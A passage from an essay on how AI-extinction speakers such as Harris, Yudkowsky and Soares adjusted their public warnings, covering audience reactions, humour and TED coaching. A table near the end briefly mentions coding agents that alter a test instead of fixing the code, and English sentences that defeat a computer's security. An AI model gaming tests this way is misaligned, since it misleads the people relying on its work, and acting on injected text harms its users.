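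The public would not necessarily respond like the Harvard newcomers, 60 percent of whom (9 of 15) raised their estimates. Even if these 15 had been a random sample of newcomers, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 32 to 84 percent. They were not a random sample, because all of them had chosen to spend an evening hearing about human extinction.

In a hypothetical country of 1,000 adults, 450 are worried about extinction from AI. Ten of the adults attend a lecture, 8 of them already worried, and it persuades the other 2. The share who are worried rises from 80 to 100 percent in the room, but only from 45 to 45.2 percent in the country.

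Organisers could measure how unusual their audience is by asking a question from a recent national survey, word for word, as people arrive. If they asked it again at the end, they could also see how far the event moved the audience towards or away from the public's view.

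## Did speakers change their talks because of audience reactions?

A survey like the one at Harvard can show a speaker which listeners changed their views and by how much. Most speakers hear only laughter and applause, and they seldom explain in public how they responded. The best evidence that a reaction changed a talk is the speaker saying so. A difference between two recordings is weak evidence, because speakers also change their talks when they have less time, a new audience or new facts. Advice from viewers shows what they wanted changed, but the speaker may not have followed it.

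A difference in wording between two recorded talks doesn't show that an audience reaction caused it. For example, the approaching aliens in Russell's comparison with AI were 50 years away when Harris used it in 2016 and 30 years away when Yudkowsky quoted Russell in 2018.

One small but well-documented change comes from an online discussion, where someone described explaining AI risk to their father as a problem of AI having the wrong goals. The father concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky, but not a threat to humanity's existence. The writer then tried a comparison with ants, much like Harris's, and that helped. The writer knew what to fix because the father had summed up the argument and got it wrong, whereas a speaker who hears laughter from a dark hall learns much less about what to change.

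### Harris's unmoved listeners

Harris predicted that listeners would find AI catastrophe "kind of cool" before the TEDSummit audience had heard his argument, so he wasn't responding to their reactions. He may have learned to expect this from earlier audiences or from his own reactions. He also keeps his jokes away from his gravest claims, which seems deliberate, but without an earlier draft or performance we can't tell whether he learned to do this from a badly timed laugh.

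Harris was still worried about unmoved listeners in 2018, when he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky for his podcast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published the transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*. In it, Harris remarks that people struggle to connect emotionally even with the end of the world if it is 50 years away. After more than two hours, he asks what Yudkowsky would say to someone who has followed the whole conversation and still feels nothing.

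Yudkowsky says the question is how fast AI will gain power once it becomes general. He calls this "a computer science issue" and says he isn't offering a story with a moral. He recommends one of his papers rather than trying to create the feeling. Harris suggests a quicker argument, that human brains are nowhere near 40 times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. Yudkowsky finds this convincing but thinks other people may want more details.

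Neither mentions the TED audience. Harris's complaint is much the same as the one he made on stage in 2016 and repeated to NPR in 2017, so there is no sign that the laughter or applause at TEDSummit changed his approach.

Harris and Yudkowsky both seemed to be responding to people who pictured the wrong danger. Davey's summary of the 2016 talk includes Harris's disclaimer that armies of malicious robots are unlikely, and Harris repeated it in 2018 to dispel what he called a "cartoon fear". Yudkowsky added that people on all sides were annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. His 2023 TED talk included a joke about robot armies. Years of misleading pictures are a plausible reason for the disclaimers and the joke, and both speakers could have known about the misconception without a live audience.

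### What did Yudkowsky hear before and after TED?

Long before his TED talk, Yudkowsky wrote *Applause Lights*, an essay about statements that invite approval without offering anything specific. He said he was tempted to give a talk made entirely of them and see how long it took the audience to start laughing. His sample speech was about AI and began by proposing to "balance the risks and opportunities". His TED proposal to risk a war over an unmonitored data centre was much blunter. He evidently preferred bluntness already, so the bluntness of the talk isn't evidence that an audience had changed him.

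Reports of other people's reactions do seem to have influenced Yudkowsky. A few weeks before TED, Time magazine published his call for a moratorium on further AI training runs. The next day, an interviewer asked why he had written it when governments would probably not agree. He replied that he had thought so too, but that his friends kept contradicting him and pointing to people outside the tech world.

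He apparently drew on similar reports at TED. In *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says near the end that he has heard people outside the tech industry "are getting this point faster than people inside it". This is fairly good evidence that news of friendly reactions encouraged him to publicly propose things he thought governments would reject. But his friends were giving their impressions of conversations, not reporting laughter or applause at his talks.

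Viewers of the TED video gave him plenty of advice. One, who had entered the field because of him, thought he should quickly improve as a speaker or step aside, because his manner made people look for reasons to disagree. The complaint that he moved too fast between steps was in effect advice to slow down. Another viewer advised dropping the terms "paperclip maximizer" and "squiggle maximizer" (an AI that converts everything it can into something worthless) because they make the idea sound like a joke. That viewer also found nanotechnology too much like science fiction and preferred examples such as an engineered virus or an attack on nuclear facilities.

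Yudkowsky had already moved away from paperclips. He told Harris in 2018 that he had probably come up with the example, originally to describe an AI whose goals happened by chance to favour a tiny molecular shape like a paperclip. Retellings turned it into a story about a factory whose owners had foolishly told an AI to make paperclips. At TED he spoke of "tiny molecular squiggles", which no factory owner would ask an AI to make. The misunderstanding is a good explanation for the new wording, although he didn't give it as his reason on stage. The viewer wanted to get rid of squiggles too, so the new wording evidently had its own problem.

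Other viewers doubted that Yudkowsky needed more polish. The one who had credited the ovation to his sincerity argued that a skilled performer might have an ulterior motive, and that an experienced speaker might have to pretend to be less polished to get the same reception. This viewer suggested putting both kinds of speaker on stage. Someone, apparently the person who had told Yudkowsky to improve or step aside, replied that this was an excellent point. They added that he had sounded condescending in every earlier presentation but not in this one, and that condescension might have been the real problem.

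A smoother speaker might also have received an ovation. A later commenter thought Yudkowsky had improved over the previous year, citing a podcast interview, but practice could explain any improvement.

### What changed around the 2025 book?

Soares gives the clearest account of reactions changing what a speaker did. He explained how *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came about in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, about two and a half months before the book came out in September 2025. He had noticed that the message was working in private meetings with elected officials in Washington, and he told Yudkowsky that it was the right time for a book.

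In the Making Sense episode *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Soares tells Harris that he brought many arguments to meetings with policymakers. He would start with the simple case, and was astonished when they told him it made sense.

This is strong evidence that reactions led to the book, but not that they changed how Soares spoke. The reactions also came from officials in private, who could say what they thought, rather than from an audience in a hall. Soares offers two other reasons why the conversations had become easier. ChatGPT had made policymakers pay attention to AI, and people outside Silicon Valley didn't have salaries that depended on rejecting his argument. He might therefore have had the same success without changing how he spoke.

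He had also been urging people to speak bluntly for a few years by then. He believes that listeners notice whether speakers are ashamed of their views, and treat those views accordingly. At one dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought about AI. The boldest remark was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity.

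Praise from early readers of the book also encouraged Soares. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said there wasn't time to read it. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they asked declined to comment. The praise confirmed what Soares already believed about bluntness, so it can't be what first persuaded him.

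Soares's account of SB 1047, a failed California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, shows how hard it is to learn from a reaction. He had advised the drafters to be more explicit about extinction. After the legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it, one drafter concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would not ask for annual reports. He admits the evidence fit both views. Speakers who hear awkward laughter after a warning could likewise tone it down next time or make it plainer.

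One reader thought Soares had once been less sure about speaking boldly, and asked him to write about which events had changed his mind. Such an account would be much better evidence than a comparison of his recorded talks.

### Razor crabs at Harvard

Soares opened his 2026 Harvard talk by asking the audience to imagine mad scientists breeding incredibly intelligent razor crabs to control factories, robots and weapons, according to The Tech. "Maybe you would laugh it off," he said, but he added that people should start to worry well before the crabs win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He then pointed to headlines about AI models winning such medals.

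Like Harris, Soares described a reaction he expected people to have and then argued against it, which doesn't show that an earlier audience had laughed at him. He did mention one real reaction, that many people misunderstand the book's title and think humanity is doomed. "The book title starts with 'If,'" he said. Leberecht had left out the same condition when he quoted Yudkowsky's TED talk. Soares didn't say whether he had met this misunderstanding at talks, in reviews or in conversation.

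Yudkowsky's appearances around the book are hard to compare with his TED talk because the formats were so different. At The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, he hosted a session with the same title as the book and spent about an hour there taking questions. The journalist Casey Newton called it fascinating and the most memorable session he attended, but also described Yudkowsky as a polarising figure. Questions let a speaker explain whatever a particular audience finds confusing, which isn't possible in a six-minute scripted talk.

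In December 2025, Soares was a guest on Live from the Table, the podcast of the New York comedy club the Comedy Cellar, in the episode *AI Expert and NYT Bestselling Author of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Authors promoting a book accept many kinds of invitations, so his appearance isn't evidence that he had decided to be funnier.

### New AI systems, coaches and clocks

Many of the changes in these speakers' warnings between 2018 and 2026 followed changes in AI. The table compares the 2018 podcast with the 2025 podcast and the Harvard talk.

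| Subject | 2018 | 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of progress | AlphaZero, which taught itself chess and Go | Gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad |
| AI with access to the internet | Harris assumes, for the sake of argument, that nobody would be so stupid | Harris is surprised that companies release useful models almost immediately |
| Hollywood plots | Yudkowsky says they require somebody to be stupid | Yudkowsky is surprised that confusing English sentences really can defeat a computer's security |
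| Pursuing the wrong goal | Paperclips, or destroying the world to copy a strawberry | Coding agents that alter a test instead of fixing the code |

The newer examples also sound less like science fiction, as some of Yudkowsky's viewers had asked. But speakers could have made the same changes just from reading the news, without following that advice.

MIRI's reason for speaking to the public more was also mostly technical, and didn't depend on how audiences reacted. Soares and Yudkowsky said on Making Sense that the institute had first tried to work out how to make a superintelligence do what its builders intend. They decided that AI was advancing too quickly for this research to succeed in time, and turned to warning people.

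TED itself changes how people speak. Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, says he had learned that audiences usually responded well if he talked as he normally did, even when he was clearly nervous. But in the blog's *Doing a TED Talk* (2016), he insists that a TED talk is not an ordinary speaking engagement.

A physicist who prepared a talk for a TED event in New York said the organisers repeatedly stressed the six-minute limit. Most of his practice runs had gone slightly over, so he dropped a few phrases. At rehearsal he was told that the content was fine but that he should try to make eye contact with the audience. If Yudkowsky cut a joke or a pause from his own six-minute talk, the time limit or coaching could have been the reason. One viewer credited TED's coaching with making Yudkowsky's talk better than his other appearances, but he had about four days to prepare, so he can't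 have had much coaching.

### Advice after the Munk Debate

Munk Debates released Griffiths's interviews with the four speakers on 4 July 2023, 12 days after the Toronto debate. Griffiths had recorded them beforehand, so they are evidence of how the speakers planned to argue and not of what they learned from the debate.

Someone who was evidently Bengio replied to the analysis by von Wendt, a critic on his own side. He thanked von Wendt for a very good summary, corrected an estimate that von Wendt had misreported, and added that he had read some AI safety papers for about a decade but had only recently begun writing about the subject. He did not promise to debate differently.

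Von Wendt proposed directly answering the sceptics' familiar rules of thumb, such as that people have always feared new technology. One reader suggested opening the debate by listing the objections the other side would raise and explaining why each fails. This could make the objections sound stale by the time LeCun and Mitchell raised them, but each speaker had only six minutes to open, and the list might include points the other side would never have made. The same reader advised telling the audience, as Tegmark already had on stage, that the case for the motion only had to meet a low standard to earn their support.

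Some of the advice came from people who had not followed the debate closely. One reader, who hadn't watched it, suggested agreeing with Mitchell about the harms AI already causes and then arguing that more powerful AI would cause larger ones. Another wrote at length about how to answer Mitchell before discovering that the views they were answering belonged to a different researcher with the same surname. Most of the advice also assumed that Bengio and Tegmark had lost support, which is uncertain.

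### Should a warning make people laugh?

Humour might help a warning reach people who would otherwise ignore it. Shoda and Yamanaka found that popular TED talks tend to contain more laughter, although good speakers may be both funnier and more popular. Chaiken's results suggest that jokes, if they make a speaker more likable, could help most with listeners who have had little reason to think about AI risk.

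A joke can also help explain an argument. Soares used the crabs to illustrate that AI companies grow their systems by training them and don't design their inner workings. Listeners who would stop the crab breeders then have to explain why AI is different. Most of Harris's jokes don't explain his argument, so NPR could leave them out without damaging it.

In an online discussion about using humour to promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, one person recommended what the blogger Scott Alexander calls "microhumor", small touches that might make a reader smile but aren't really jokes. These would suit a short warning because the speaker doesn't have to wait for a laugh, and the audience won't notice if nobody laughs.

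One argument against humour is that listeners look to one another to decide how worried to be. In the 2018 conversation published by MIRI, Yudkowsky described experiments in which smoke came under the door of a room with three people in it. Someone reacted only about a third of the time, because people tried to look calm and took the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong. He used this to explain why people might ignore signs that dangerous AI is close. Laughter in a hall could have the same effect, since each person hears that many others are not alarmed, but the experiments didn't test this.

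Soares thinks listeners copy a speaker's attitude, which is another reason for caution. If a speaker jokes about extinction, the audience may feel they don't need to worry about it. Humour can also leave people unsure what the speaker means. A participant in one online argument about AI doom complained that a post joked about which of its parts were jokes. Yudkowsky risked similar confusion at TED.

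The laughter experiments by Cai and colleagues don't settle the argument, because they measured only how funny people found the material. The subject of the jokes probably matters more than their number. Listeners who laugh at a careless engineer or a film robot can still take the danger seriously, and may even find the engineer more worrying. A joke about everyone dying is riskier, because the speaker is asking listeners to laugh at what they are supposed to fear.
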